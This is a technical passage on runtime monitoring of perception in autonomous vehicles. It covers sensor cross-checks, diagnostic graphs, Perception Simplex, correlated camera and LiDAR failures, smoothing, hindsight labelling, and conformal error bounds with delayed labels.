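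The monitor can recover most of this sensitivity by comparing preimages instead of using a single threshold. The camera's contract allows its output of 0.95 for offsets from 0.55 to 1.05, and the LiDAR's contract allows its output of 1.3 for offsets from 1.2 to 1.4. No offset satisfies both contracts, so at least one module has violated its contract. For a car at 1.3, this test is certain to detect camera errors above 0.3 metres. For a car at 1.05, the figure is again 0.6 metres, because the LiDAR output can be consistent with a car in the inner zone, where the camera's allowance is larger.

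If engineers trust the LiDAR's bound, they can use the range from 1.2 to 1.4 as region C in the region test, which then returns "violated" for the camera. Otherwise, the alarm applies to the camera and LiDAR as a pair and doesn't identify which one violated its bound.

Both tests assume that the two outputs refer to the same moment. If they are one step apart and the car can move 0.1 metres sideways per step, the threshold has to rise from 0.5 to 0.6 metres.

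### Odometry, maps and steering

The second measurement can also be the distance the car has travelled, as measured by wheel sensors. A monitor can compare this with the displacement it computes from successive images. The threshold then has to allow for wheel slip as well as the camera's error. Like the earlier comparison with the steering commands, this one cannot reveal a constant shift in the camera's position estimates.

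A map that gives the lane width can reveal some errors in where a camera module places the lane markings. If the lane is 4 metres wide, a car 1.3 metres right of the centre is 0.7 metres from the right-hand marking and 3.3 metres from the left-hand one. If the module places only the right-hand marking 0.35 metres too far away, the two distances add up to 4.35 metres, which contradicts the map. If it shifts both markings to the right by 0.35 metres, the distances still add up to 4 metres, so the map does not reveal the error.

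The car's speed and steering angle provide a check on its estimated heading. In a simple model without tyre slip, the heading changes at a rate of v·tan(δ)/ℓ, where v is the speed, δ the angle of the front wheels and ℓ the distance between the axles. At 10 metres per second, with the front wheels at 2 degrees and the axles 2.7 metres apart, the heading should change by 7.4 degrees per second. If the camera module reports a change of only 4 degrees after one second, either its heading estimates are wrong or the tyres are slipping.

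### Diagnostic graphs

With several sensors, the pattern of agreements and disagreements can help locate the fault. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) organises these comparisons in a diagnostic graph. The graph lists the possible failure modes of each module and output, such as a missed obstacle, and connects each consistency test to its scope, which is the set of failure modes that could affect the test's result.

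They describe three deterministic models of a test, all of which assume that it passes when nothing in its scope is faulty:

| Model | Result if some failure modes in the scope are active | Result if all are active |
|---|---|---|
| OR | fail | fail |
| Weak-OR | fail | pass or fail |
| Weaker-OR | pass or fail | pass or fail |

Weak-OR allows for two modules making the same mistake, such as two classifiers trained on similar data that give an object the same wrong label. Weaker-OR also allows a test to miss a single fault.

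The deterministic identification algorithm looks for the smallest set of active failure modes that explains all the test results. Under the Weaker-OR model, every failed test must have at least one active failure mode in its scope, and a module with a faulty output must itself be faulty. If the LiDAR and the radar agree with each other but not with the camera, the smallest explanation is a camera fault. That explanation would be wrong if the LiDAR and the radar both missed an obstacle that the camera detected. According to the *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), this can happen with stationary objects, because algorithms sometimes fail to separate them from the background.

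The probabilistic algorithm looks for the most likely set of faults instead. In the "Noisy-OR" model of a test, failure mode i triggers the test with probability p_d,i when it is active and causes a false alarm with probability p_a,i when it is not. With fᵢ = 1 for an active failure mode and 0 for an inactive one,

P(test passes) = ∏ᵢ (1 − p_d,i)^fᵢ (1 − p_a,i)^(1 − fᵢ).

A factor graph combines these probabilities with prior knowledge, such as how often each module fails, by representing the joint probability as a product of terms that each involve only a few variables. Antonante and colleagues also tried graph neural networks, which learn to predict the faults directly from the test results.

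The Noisy-OR formula handles shared errors badly. If each of two sensors has a detection probability of 0.9 and a false-alarm probability of 0.02, the formula gives a test comparing them a 9.8% chance of passing when one is faulty and a 1% chance when both are. But if both miss the same obstacle, their obstacle counts match, so a test that compares the counts always passes. The framework allows other probability models, so engineers could include shared errors if they knew how often these occur.

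### How many faults the tests can tell apart

A diagnostic graph is κ-diagnosable if the test results always identify the active failure modes correctly when at most κ are active. This requires that no two sets of up to κ failure modes can produce the same results.

Identifying up to κ simultaneous faults from Weak-OR tests that each compare two failure modes requires κ ≤ (N − 1)/2, where N is the number of failure modes, and at least κ tests for each failure mode. For two sensors with one failure mode each and one test between them, the largest κ is 0, because either sensor could have caused a disagreement. For three such sensors with a test between each pair, it is 1. If two of the three are faulty and make the same mistake, the test results are the same as if only the third were faulty.

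Antonante and colleagues found that the graph in their driving experiments is 5-diagnosable with OR tests, 3-diagnosable with Weak-OR tests and 0-diagnosable with Weaker-OR tests. These numbers count the failure modes of both modules and outputs. In the experiments, a module counted as faulty whenever its output was, so errors in two sensors' outputs activated at least four failure modes. The Weak-OR guarantee therefore covers faults in only one sensor at a time. The deterministic algorithm in the experiments used the Weaker-OR model, which gives no guarantee for this graph.

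### Driving experiments with diagnostic graphs

One study monitored obstacle detection in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, on a simulated car. The system had LiDAR, camera and radar detectors, and a fourth module that fused their results. Each module's output could fail in three ways: a missing or invented obstacle, a position error of more than 2.5 metres, or a wrong object type. These 12 output failure modes, plus one for each module itself, made 16 in total. For each of the six pairs of outputs, three tests compared the number of obstacles, their positions and their types.

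The position test failed if two outputs placed the same obstacle at least 2.5 metres apart. By the disagreement inequality, two outputs that are each within 2.5 metres of the obstacle's true position can be up to 5 metres apart. A failed position test therefore does not prove that either output was faulty, which contradicts an assumption of all three deterministic models. A threshold just above 5 metres would avoid these false alarms but miss more faults.

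The ten driving scenarios included a hidden pedestrian, an overturned truck and a cyclist crossing a junction, at different times of day and in different weather. The monitor ran the tests every 0.3 seconds. Of the 1,650 resulting samples, the researchers used 165 for the final evaluation, in which they compared the predicted state of each failure mode with the simulator's data:

| Method | All failure modes correct | Outputs only | Modules only |
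|---|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 93.3% | 96.7% | 83.0% |
| Best graph neural network | 92.8% | 96.5% | 82.0% |
| Smallest explanation | 91.1% | 93.7% | 83.2% |
| Blame the less reliable sensor | 92.4% | 94.7% | 85.6% |
| Blame everything in a failed test's scope | 84.8% | 89.1% | 72.1% |

The advantage over blaming whichever sensor the researchers had ranked in advance as less reliable was less than one percentage point. The percentages are also high partly because most failure modes are inactive most of the time. On these data, the factor graph had a precision of 85% and a recall of 67%, so it missed about a third of the active failure modes. When deciding only whether any output was faulty, it was right in 88.5% of samples, compared with 89.1% for the simple methods, a difference of one sample.

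The paper also gives a limit on how many mistakes to expect in future. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average number of wrong labels per sample exceeds the average in the data by no more than

N √(ln(2/δ) / (2m))

where m is the number of samples. For 16 failure modes, 165 samples and 95% confidence, this margin is about 1.7 wrong labels per sample. The result assumes independent samples, which tests 0.3 seconds apart are not.

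In another scenario, which was not in the algorithms' training data, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it but the camera did not, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. At 8.43 metres per second, the car needed 1.4 seconds to stop. The deer then left the radar's field of view and entered the LiDAR's, but the LiDAR also failed to detect it. Because the camera and the LiDAR agreed, the monitor reported no fault until the radar detected the deer again. In ten runs of this scenario with different light and weather, the first alarm came an average of 7.54 seconds before the collision, with no false alarms.

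Factor-graph inference took less than a millisecond on average. *Reliable Robotic Perception* (Antonante, 2024) later extended the approach to estimate how much risk a fault poses to the vehicle, since mislocating a car on the other side of a divided road matters less than missing a pedestrian ahead.

### Perception Simplex

A disagreement between two modules is easier to interpret if engineers can prove what one of them will detect. In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) pair a neural obstacle detector with a classical LiDAR algorithm whose detection limit they derive mathematically. If the classical algorithm reports an obstacle that the neural detector does not, and the car could hit it before stopping, a safety program applies the brakes. The classical algorithm's detection may be false, in which case the car brakes unnecessarily.

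The classical algorithm, Depth Clustering, detects obstacles without needing to recognise what they are. A rotating LiDAR has several laser beams stacked vertically, each at a fixed angle. For every direction, the algorithm starts with the lowest beam, which it assumes has hit the ground, and computes the slope between each measured point and the next. A change in slope of more than 10 degrees marks the start of an obstacle.

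The geometry determines which obstacles this will find. A beam that leaves the sensor at height H_L and points downwards at an angle ξ is at height

H_L − D·tan(ξ)

when it reaches distance D. An upright obstacle on flat ground is always detected if two beams hit it. If only one does, the slope from the last ground point must exceed the threshold. The researchers extended the analysis to sloping ground, tilted obstacles, gaps beneath obstacles and measurement noise. With the LiDAR used for the Waymo Open Dataset, a collection of recordings from real roads, the minimum detectable height was below half a metre at all distances up to 75 metres in the cases they plotted.

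The proof holds only if the beams return from the first solid surface they meet, so it does not cover heavy fog, smoke, or surfaces that absorb, mirror or transmit almost all the light. The obstacle must also be wide enough for a beam to hit it (17 centimetres at 75 metres), and at least one beam must reach the ground in front of it.

From the detection distance, Bansal and colleagues derive a maximum safe speed. If a is the car's braking deceleration, L the worst-case computing delay and D the detection distance minus a safety margin, this speed is

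v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL.

Below it, the car will not hit a stationary obstacle that the neural detector has missed, provided the obstacle is at least the specified height. The guarantee also covers obstacles moving away from the car, but not ones moving towards it. The safety program stops intervening once the neural detector detects the obstacle, even if the driving software then drives the car into it.

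For the simulated car and an obstacle 0.75 metres high, the limit was 17.71 metres per second, or about 64 kilometres per hour. This corresponds to a detection distance of about 21 metres, although the LiDAR's range was 100 metres. The calculation used a delay of 10 milliseconds, but the measured worst cases for the safety program's two parts add up to 48 milliseconds, which would lower the limit to about 17.4 metres per second.

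Fog reduces it much more. The paper's rule of thumb is that LiDAR range shrinks tenfold in haze and a hundredfold in dense fog. A range of 10 metres lowers the limit to about 12 metres per second, and a range of 1 metre removes the guarantee because the lowest beam on the simulated car reaches the ground only after 3.9 metres.

The researchers tested the classical algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from the Waymo data. Of 98,224 labelled objects, 7,565 were far enough away to meet the algorithm's assumptions and posed a collision risk. An automatic comparison confirmed that the algorithm had detected 7,402 of these. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that it had detected them too. They attributed 153 of the discrepancies to labels that were larger than the object or misplaced, and ten to an object that the algorithm had split into two.

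In 2,400 simulations, a car approached a stationary vehicle from 10 to 100 metres away at 5 to 40 metres per second. In a third of these, the vehicle was deleted from the neural detector's output. The results were the same as with immediate braking when the starting speed was below the limit, but there were more collisions when it was above.

The proof covers only the step that separates obstacles from the ground. Later steps group the points and filter out noise, and a fault there could still remove a real obstacle. If a surface absorbs the laser light, a neural detector that uses the same LiDAR will lack the same data, so both detectors can wrongly report a clear road.

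### How often sensors fail together

Cross-checking works best when one sensor's errors are unrelated to the other's. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, measured how far this holds for cameras and LiDAR. They ran a camera-only and a LiDAR-only neural detector on the same recordings from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and recorded which of 187,544 labelled objects each had found. If misses were independent, the share of objects missed by both would be the product of the two individual miss rates:

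| Distance | Missed by camera | Missed by LiDAR | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10 to 30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30 to 50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |

Across all distances, the correlation between the camera and LiDAR detectors' misses was about 0.4. When the camera detector missed an object, the LiDAR detector also missed it 58% of the time, compared with 19% when the camera detector found it. Distance explains part of this, since distant objects are harder for both to detect, but even within each distance band, the detectors missed the same object more often than they would have if their misses were independent. A monitor that compared the two detectors would have found no disagreement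 on half of the objects that at least one of them missed, because both had missed them.

These miss rates are high partly because the study counted a badly placed detection as a miss. They also depend on the two detectors, and fewer objects were missed by both when the detectors were stronger. The data do not separate the effects of weather, so they do not show how much fog would increase the correlation.

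Neural networks can make the same mistakes even when they receive different data. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) simulated different sensors by giving networks up to five two-dimensional views of three-dimensional handwritten digits. The different views reduced the correlation between the networks' errors, but not enough to reduce the amount of test data needed as much as independent subsystems would.

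### Common causes

When faults are rare, even a small correlation removes most of the benefit of a second sensor. If each of two sensors fails with probability p and their failures have a correlation of ρ, the probability that both fail is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If two sensors each fail with probability 1 in 10,000 and their failures are uncorrelated, the probability that both fail at once is 1 in 100 million. With a correlation of 0.01, it is about 1 in a million, a hundred times higher. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) therefore requires engineers who validate redundant sensors separately to verify that the sensors are independent or to include the dependence in the statistical model.

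Fog is an obvious common cause of camera and LiDAR errors, because both sensors rely on light. Radar is much less sensitive to fog, so comparing the camera with radar is more useful than comparing it with LiDAR when detecting cars in fog. But radar does not detect painted lane markings, so it could not replace either sensor in the lane example. Heat is a less obvious common cause. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca et al., 2026) reviews research on calibration drift caused by temperature in both LiDAR and radar.

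A shared map can introduce the same error into the outputs of physically unrelated sensors. Suppose the camera and LiDAR modules both locate the car relative to nearby buildings, then use the same map to convert this position into an offset from the lane centre. If the map shows the lane centre 35 centimetres from its real position, both modules can report an offset of 0.95 metres when the true offset is 1.3 metres. Shared training data can have a similar effect, because networks trained on the same data may all make errors on an unusual object that is missing from it.

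Adding sensors does not help if they share the cause of the fault. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging redundancy by the capabilities and failure conditions it covers rather than by the number of sensors. A third camera protects against a broken lens but not against darkness. For the constant lane shift, a position sensor that does not use the lane map would help more than another camera module that does.

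Engineers can test some of the causes that make several sensors fail together by adding artificial faults to recorded data. Possenti and colleagues provide 94 programs for this (41 for cameras, 27 for LiDAR and 26 for radar), each with four levels of severity. By adding fog to simultaneous camera and LiDAR recordings, engineers could count how often both sensors miss the same object, so that comparing them shows no disagreement. The result would apply only to the causes they included, and only to the extent that the artificial fog resembles real fog.

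## Estimating past states from later observations

A vehicle's later observations often provide more information about a past state. A hindsight estimate of that state uses these observations as well as earlier ones. A monitor can use this estimate in place of the unknown true state to check the perception module's output from that time. The result is delayed, and an error in the hindsight estimate can make it wrong.

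### Smoothing

A Kalman filter estimates the state from the outputs so far, while a smoother also uses the outputs that came afterwards. Fixed-interval smoothing estimates every state in a finished recording from the whole recording, whereas fixed-lag smoothing runs during operation and always estimates the state a set number of steps back (Särkkä, 2012, *Lecture 7*).

For a whole recording, engineers commonly use the Rauch–Tung–Striebel smoother, which Särkkä and Svensson (2023), in *Bayesian Filtering and Smoothing*, set out in full. The filter first runs forwards and stores its estimate mₖ and covariance Pₖ at each step k. It also stores its prediction for the next step, m⁻ₖ₊₁ = f(mₖ), and the covariance of that prediction, P⁻ₖ₊₁ = F Pₖ Fᵀ + Q. Here f is the motion model, F its matrix of derivatives and Q the covariance of the random disturbances. The smoother then works backwards from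 the last step, where the smoothed and filtered estimates are the same:

Gₖ = Pₖ Fᵀ (P⁻ₖ₊₁)⁻¹

mˢₖ = mₖ + Gₖ (mˢₖ₊₁ − m⁻ₖ₊₁)

Pˢₖ = Pₖ + Gₖ (Pˢₖ₊₁ − P⁻ₖ₊₁) Gₖᵀ

The superscript s marks smoothed values. The bracket in the second line is the difference between the filter's prediction for step k + 1 and the estimate for that step based on all the data. The gain Gₖ determines how much this difference changes the estimate for step k.

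Suppose a single number changes by a random amount with variance 1 at each step, and a sensor measures it with error variance 1. The filter's variance settles where P = (P + 1)/(P + 2), which gives 0.618. The predicted variance is then 1.618 and the smoothing gain is 0.382, so the smoothed variance settles at 0.447. Most of this improvement comes from the first later measurement, which lowers the variance to 0.472. A second lowers it to 0.451.

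The gain can be much larger in other systems. In two simulated examples from Särkkä and Svensson, smoothing reduced the typical error from 0.17 to 0.06 for a swinging pendulum and from 0.31 to 0.016 for a turning target.

Smoothing does not remove a constant sensor bias. If every measurement is too high by b, the filter's estimates and predictions settle b too high. The bias cancels in the bracketed difference, so the smoothed estimates are also b too high, and the calculated variance is still 0.447. For the car that stays at 1.3 metres while its module reports 0.95 at every step, the smoothed offset is 0.95 and the apparent error is zero.

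Smoothing is more useful against faults that end. In the earlier Kalman filter example, nine outputs of 0.95 pulled the estimate from 1.3 down to 0.96, and the region test wrongly returned "satisfied". If the module then recovers and outputs 1.3 again, the smoother raises the estimate for the ninth bad step to 1.10, with a 95% region from 1.03 to 1.17. The verdict for that step changes to "undecided", but the region still excludes the true offset.

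A monitor can also exclude the tested output from the calculation, so that a single bad output cannot shift the estimate towards itself. In this example, excluding it widens the region only from 6.7 to 7.5 centimetres on either side. This helps little when nine outputs in a row are bad, because the neighbouring outputs contain the same error.

Later data can narrow a set of possible states in the same way. Under the lane contract, an output of 1.3 is consistent with offsets from 0.9 to 1.0 and from 1.2 to 1.4. If the next output is 1.45, the car must then be at an offset of at least 1.35. It can move only 0.1 metres per step, so it was at 1.25 or more one step earlier, which rules out the lower interval. Like the set-membership test, this reasoning assumes the contract and so cannot confirm it.

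### Later views from closer range

Hindsight can also help because the vehicle gets a better view. Suppose a car estimates its distance from a stop line when the line is 40 metres ahead, a range at which the contract allows an error of 3 metres. When the car is 5 metres from the line, it can measure the distance to within 0.1 metres. Its wheel sensors measure the 35 metres travelled in between with an error of up to 1%, or 0.35 metres. Adding the two measurements gives the earlier distance to within 0.45 metres.

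Let r be the largest possible error of the hindsight estimate and d the difference between that estimate and the original output. The output's true error then lies between d − r and d + r. If the bound H is the same for all states within r of the estimate, the contract was satisfied if d ≤ H − r and violated if d > H + r. Between these two thresholds, the monitor can't decide. In the stop line example, it returns "satisfied" if d is at most 2.55 metres and "violated" if d is above 3.45 metres. If r exceeds H, the monitor can never return "satisfied". If H varies among the states within r of the estimate, the monitor has to apply the region test to all of them.

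Past positions are harder to estimate for moving objects, because wheel sensors measure only the car's own movement. If the object is a vehicle ahead whose average speed is known to within 1 metre per second, its position 1.75 seconds ago is uncertain by another 1.75 metres. With r = 2.2 metres, the verdict is "satisfied" only for differences up to 0.8 metres and "violated" only for differences above 5.2 metres.

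Rabiee and Biswas (2023), in *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots*, use refined estimates in this way to collect examples of perception errors without human labels. They take the robot's latest estimate of an earlier state, carry it forward to the time of an output, and treat the difference between the two as a sample of the output's error. A neural network then learns to predict the distribution of these errors from the sensor data. The method assumes that estimates of a past state become more accurate as more data arrive. Rabiee and Biswas consider this assumption reasonable for programs that keep revising their estimates, but it fails if the later data contain the same bias.

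### The cost of waiting

In the stop-line example, the verdict arrives 1.75 seconds after the output. A car braking at 5 m/s² needs v²/(2a) = 40 m to stop from 20 m/s, so it must start braking at the moment of the output to stop in time. If it waits for the verdict, it starts braking 5 m from the line and crosses it at 18.7 m/s.

A slower car, travelling at 15 metres per second, needs 22.5 metres to stop, which leaves 17.5 metres, or 1.17 seconds, for collecting evidence. But an earlier verdict has to rely on a view from further away, which makes it less sensitive. If the car's measurement at 25 metres is accurate only to 1 metre, the hindsight error is 1.15 metres, and the monitor can prove a violation only if the difference exceeds 4.15 metres.

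Once the better measurement is available, the controller can also use it directly, so checking the old output against it does not further improve the car's estimate of where the line is. The check does provide evidence about the perception module, which is useful if the same fault is likely to continue.

### Offline labelling of driving logs

Companies already use later observations on a large scale to label recorded drives. In *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2021) describe a system from the driverless-car company Waymo. A neural network first detects objects in the LiDAR data, and a tracker links the detections of each object over time. For a parked car, the system merges the laser points from every frame and fits a single box to them. For a moving car, another network refines the box at each moment using earlier and later frames.

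The researchers judged each box by its overlap with the reference label, which is the volume the two boxes share divided by the volume they cover together. For moving vehicles, 58.0% of boxes reached an overlap of 0.8 when the refinement network used a single frame. This rose to 63.6% with two more frames on each side and 65.8% with the whole track. The experiment added past and future frames at the same time, so it does not isolate the benefit of the future ones.

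To compare the program with people, Qi and colleagues asked three experienced labellers to relabel five 20-second recordings independently. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *DetZero*, later tested an improved system on the same recordings. It also tracks objects backwards in time and combines the forward and backward tracks. The scores are average precision for vehicles, which runs from 0 to 100 and reflects both missed objects and false detections:

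| Labels | Required overlap 0.7 | Required overlap 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Human relabelling | 86.45 | 60.49 |
| Qi and colleagues | 85.37 | 56.93 |
| Ma and colleagues | 90.24 | 67.61 |

On five recordings, the later system reproduced the reference labels better than people working with less information did. Human annotators also made the reference labels, so the scores measure agreement with those labels, not with surveyed positions. According to Ma and colleagues, the people who relabelled the recordings used single frames, whereas the reference labels drew on many.

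An engineer also needs to convert overlap scores into distances before comparing them with a contract. If a box has the right size and direction but is a distance s too far forward, its overlap with the correct box of length ℓ is (ℓ − s)/(ℓ + s). For a car 4.5 metres long, an overlap of 0.7 allows a shift of up to 0.79 metres, and 0.8 allows 0.5 metres. For a sideways shift of a car 1.8 metres wide, the limits are 0.32 and 0.2 metres. Labels of this quality could help to check a contract that allows 2 metres of error along the road, like the one Goyal and colleagues used, but not one that allows only 0.1 metres of sideways error. Even with the whole track, about 14% of the boxes for moving vehicles had an overlap below 0.7.

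More recent systems have reduced the need for human labels. *A Differentiable Optimization Framework for Registering Sequential Bounding Boxes* (2026) cites another program, CTRL, which refines its output forward and backward in time and can exceed human accuracy on the Waymo data. In *MotionSync*, Ahuja, Sudhakar and colleagues (2026) use later frames to refine the output of an ordinary online tracker. They trained a detector on human labels for 25% of the data and their automatic labels for the rest, and it reached 96.9% of the score it achieved when trained only on human labels.

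The *MotionSync* experiments also isolate the benefit of later data better than the earlier experiments do. When human labels covered only 10% of the data, labels refined with later frames gave a detector score 3.3 points higher than labels from the same tracker without later frames. Retraining the tracker on its refined output produced 73% of the benefit of human supervision, while retraining it on its unrefined output gave worse results than not retraining it.

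### Objects that never get a label

Hindsight labels are available only for what the vehicle later sees well. *DetZero* produced fewer pedestrian labels than human annotators did, particularly for distant pedestrians. *AevaScenes* (2026), a collection of long-range LiDAR recordings, uses labels that people made from scratch for the selected recordings, because offline perception was too unreliable beyond 200 metres, where objects are often hidden and the tracker can follow them only briefly.

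This selection can make a perception module look better than it is. Suppose a car estimates the distance to 900 stop lines in clear weather and 100 in fog, and 1% of the clear-weather estimates and 20% of the fog estimates violate the contract. The true violation rate is 2.9%. If the car later gets a good view of 90% of the lines in clear weather but only 20% of those in fog, it can check 830 estimates and will find about 12 violations, a rate of 1.5%.

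Statisticians correct for such gaps by weighting each observed violation by 1 over the probability of observing it. Here, the about 8.1 violations observed in clear weather count 1/0.9 times each and the 4 observed in fog count 1/0.2 times each, which recovers the correct total of 29. The correction works only if engineers know these probabilities and every relevant situation has some chance of being observed later. An object that the car never approaches and the tracker never finds adds nothing to the count, whatever the weights.

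Whether the car gets a later view can also depend on the error itself. If the module places a stop line 10 metres too close, the car may stop early and never reach the point where it could measure the distance accurately. If the module places the line 10 metres too far away, the car will probably drive up to it. The hindsight data would then contain more overestimates of distance than underestimates, even within the same weather. A monitor that makes the car brake or hand control to a driver has a similar effect, because it prevents some of the later observations that would have shown whether the alarm was correct.

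### Errors shared by both estimates

The later measurement often comes from the same camera and neural network as the original output. Whether it can expose an error then depends on how the error changes with distance. Suppose the module overestimates every distance by 10%. It reports 44 metres when the stop line is 40 metres away and 5.5 metres when the line is 5 metres away. Adding the 35 metres travelled to the later measurement gives a hindsight estimate of 40.5 metres, which differs from the original output by 3.5 metres, just enough for the verdict "violated".

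If the module instead adds 4 metres to every distance, it reports 44 and later 9. The hindsight estimate is 9 + 35 = 44 metres, so the apparent error is zero and the monitor returns "satisfied". In both cases the original error was 4 metres, above the 3 metres the contract allows. The assumption that the close-range measurement is accurate to within 0.1 metres was false both times, but the monitor missed only the constant error.

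Ahuja and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Their refinement reduced both missed objects and broken tracks, which they attribute to filling gaps. Later frames can help recover an object that the detector briefly missed, but they cannot correct a box position that is wrong by the same amount in every frame.

Human labels are not always an independent check either. *Improving 3D Labeling in Self-Driving by Inferring Vehicle Information* (2026) describes a typical arrangement in which people adjust boxes that an offline detector has drawn. If they accept a slightly misplaced box, the detector's error becomes part of the reference. *Do Spinning Radar Doppler Velocity Measurements Improve Vehicle Detection and Tracking?* (2026) points out that the detector usually also needs human labels from the same kind of data. That paper had no such labels for its recordings, so it combined several detectors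 trained on other datasets.

A more independent reference needs a different source of information. Rabiee and Biswas suggest fitting expensive long-range LiDARs to a few vehicles in a fleet and using them to check depth estimates from the cameras that every vehicle has. *Drones as Annotators* (2026) uses drone images to help label a ground vehicle's LiDAR data. The view from above avoids some of the vehicle's blind spots but introduces errors when the two recordings are not exactly synchronised.

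### Updating a bound when labels arrive late

Hindsight labels can also help correct an error bound that no longer fits the conditions. Online conformal methods widen the bound after an error exceeds it and narrow it otherwise. To do this, they need the true values, which hindsight labels supply at least approximately.

Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, analyse an update that uses each label when it arrives. Applied to a perception error, it is

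qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + η · Σ (missᵢ − α)

where qₜ is the current bound, α the target share of misses and η the step size. The sum covers all past outputs i whose labels arrive at step t, and missᵢ is 1 if the error exceeded the bound in force at the time and 0 otherwise. With η = 5 centimetres and α = 5%, each miss raises the bound by 4.75 centimetres and each success lowers it by 0.25. Since a hindsight label is itself inexact, a cautious monitor would add the hindsight error r to the measured difference before deciding whether the output was a miss.

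If errors never exceed B and no label is more than d steps late, the expected share of misses over T steps differs from α by at most

B/(ηT) + (d + 1)/T.

This holds for any sequence of errors. For a module that gives ten outputs per second, a delay of 1.75 seconds corresponds to d = 17. With B = 5 metres and T = 10,000 steps, or about 17 minutes, the limit is 1.2 percentage points, compared with 1.0 without the delay.

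The delay has a larger effect in the short term. After a sudden change, such as the car entering fog, the bound does not react until the first new labels arrive. Once it has grown enough, up to 17 labels from earlier steps may still arrive as misses, and together they can raise it by another 81 centimetres. Each success then lowers the bound by only a quarter of a centimetre, so it takes many to bring it back down.

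El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, study a related method that keeps a window of recent errors and adjusts which quantile of them to use as the bound. If labels take τ steps to arrive, the update is

αₜ₊τ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 for a miss and αₜ is the miss rate used to choose the quantile. The level at step 19 thus depends on the result from step 1 when τ = 18, the level at step 20 on the result from step 2, and so on. The method amounts to 18 separate sequences that take turns and never share what they learn. The guarantee weakens accordingly. With γ = 0.01 and every sequence starting at 5%, the share of misses over 10,000 steps is certain to be within 1 percentage point of the target for τ = 1, but only within 17 points for τ = 18. These are worst-case limits, and the actual difference may be much smaller.

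Delay has similar drawbacks for other methods. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) also splits the steps among several copies of its algorithm when the program chooses which labels to request. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses d + 1 copies to keep the number of misses within its quota at every step, and its bound on the extra size of the prediction sets grows with d. In *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026), a delay of up to D rounds multiplies constants in the guarantee by D, and the method discards labels delayed by more than D rounds.

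Labels that never arrive require the weighting described above. Wang and Simeone consider a program that can follow only K outputs at once while waiting for their labels. The program chooses at random which outputs to follow and for how long, so the probabilities needed for the weighting are known. K can grow as slowly as the logarithm of T/d without slowing the rate at which the miss share approaches its target. In driving, however, the road and the car's own behaviour determine which objects the car sees again, and nobody knows those probabilities exactly.

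### Average coverage and sudden changes

A long-run guarantee permits long periods with a poor bound. A 5% target over 10,000 outputs allows 500 misses, and all of them could occur during the same 50 seconds of fog. El Halabi and Brandt also give a limit for coverage at a single moment. This limit depends on how much the best setting changes between an output and the arrival of its label, so a long delay does little harm in stable conditions.

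The same was true in their simulations. A delay of 40 steps made no difference when errors were independent and their distribution never changed. When the average error suddenly shifted, longer delays generally made coverage drop further, but recovery time did not increase steadily with the delay. After a shift of four standard deviations, coverage took 102 steps to recover with τ = 1, 131 with τ = 5 and 114 with τ = 40. The researchers had chosen larger update steps for the longest delays, which may explain why recovery was faster at τ = 40 than at τ = 5. At ten outputs per second, 114 steps take 11.4 seconds, during which a car at 20 metres per second travels 228 metres.

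El Halabi and Brandt compare the delay τ with the errors' memory L, the time it takes for their correlation to fall to about 37%. In one set of simulations, where each error depended partly on the previous one, adapting the bound clearly helped when τ/L was well below 1, but helped little or not at all when it was above 1. The ratio predicted performance less well for other kinds of change. It may still explain why late labels could help in fog that lasts an hour but not when low sun appears for a second between two buildings and is gone before the label arrives.

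### Uses that can tolerate the delay

Revising H is one such use, but a larger bound requires a new safety proof. If the labels show that H(x) should be 0.6 metres instead of 0.4, engineers must prove that the controller tolerates the larger error. That analysis can take days, as it did for the mountain car, so a vehicle could not repeat it while driving. Until the new proof exists, the vehicle would have to avoid the states and conditions in which the old bound fails.

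An operator can also count violations across a fleet. Undecided verdicts belong in this count, because leaving them out would hide violations close to the bound. If 10,000 hindsight checks produce 20 verdicts of "violated" and 150 of "undecided", the violation rate among the checked outputs is between 0.2% and 1.7%, provided the limit on the hindsight error is correct. The rate among all outputs may be different, because some outputs have no later observations to check them against.

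Past errors can be used to decide where a vehicle may operate later. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) describes a system that predicts how well a pedestrian detector will work at a given place from the robot's earlier visits, and allows or refuses autonomous operation there. For this use, a delay of hours in estimating the errors does no harm. The prediction may fail if the weather, the season or the perception software has changed since the last visit.

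A delayed check can trigger a useful fallback during the same drive only if the fault outlasts the delay and the car still has room to respond. For example, if a knock has moved the camera, an error detected at one stop line can trigger slowing before the next. But if the module misreads a single line and then works normally, the check comes too late to keep the car from crossing that line.

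## Monitoring the assumptions of the safety proof

A check that waits for later observations often comes too late to prevent an accident. A monitor can respond sooner by estimating whether the conditions assumed in the vehicle's safety proof still hold, rather than whether each perception output met its error bound. If the conditions hold, the proof guarantees safety, and the monitor does not need to determine any individual error.

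*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) develops this approach for vehicles with neural-network controllers. The paper's verification assumptions restrict the start state, the motion model or the measurement model, which links true states to outputs. A perception contract is an assumption about the measurement model.

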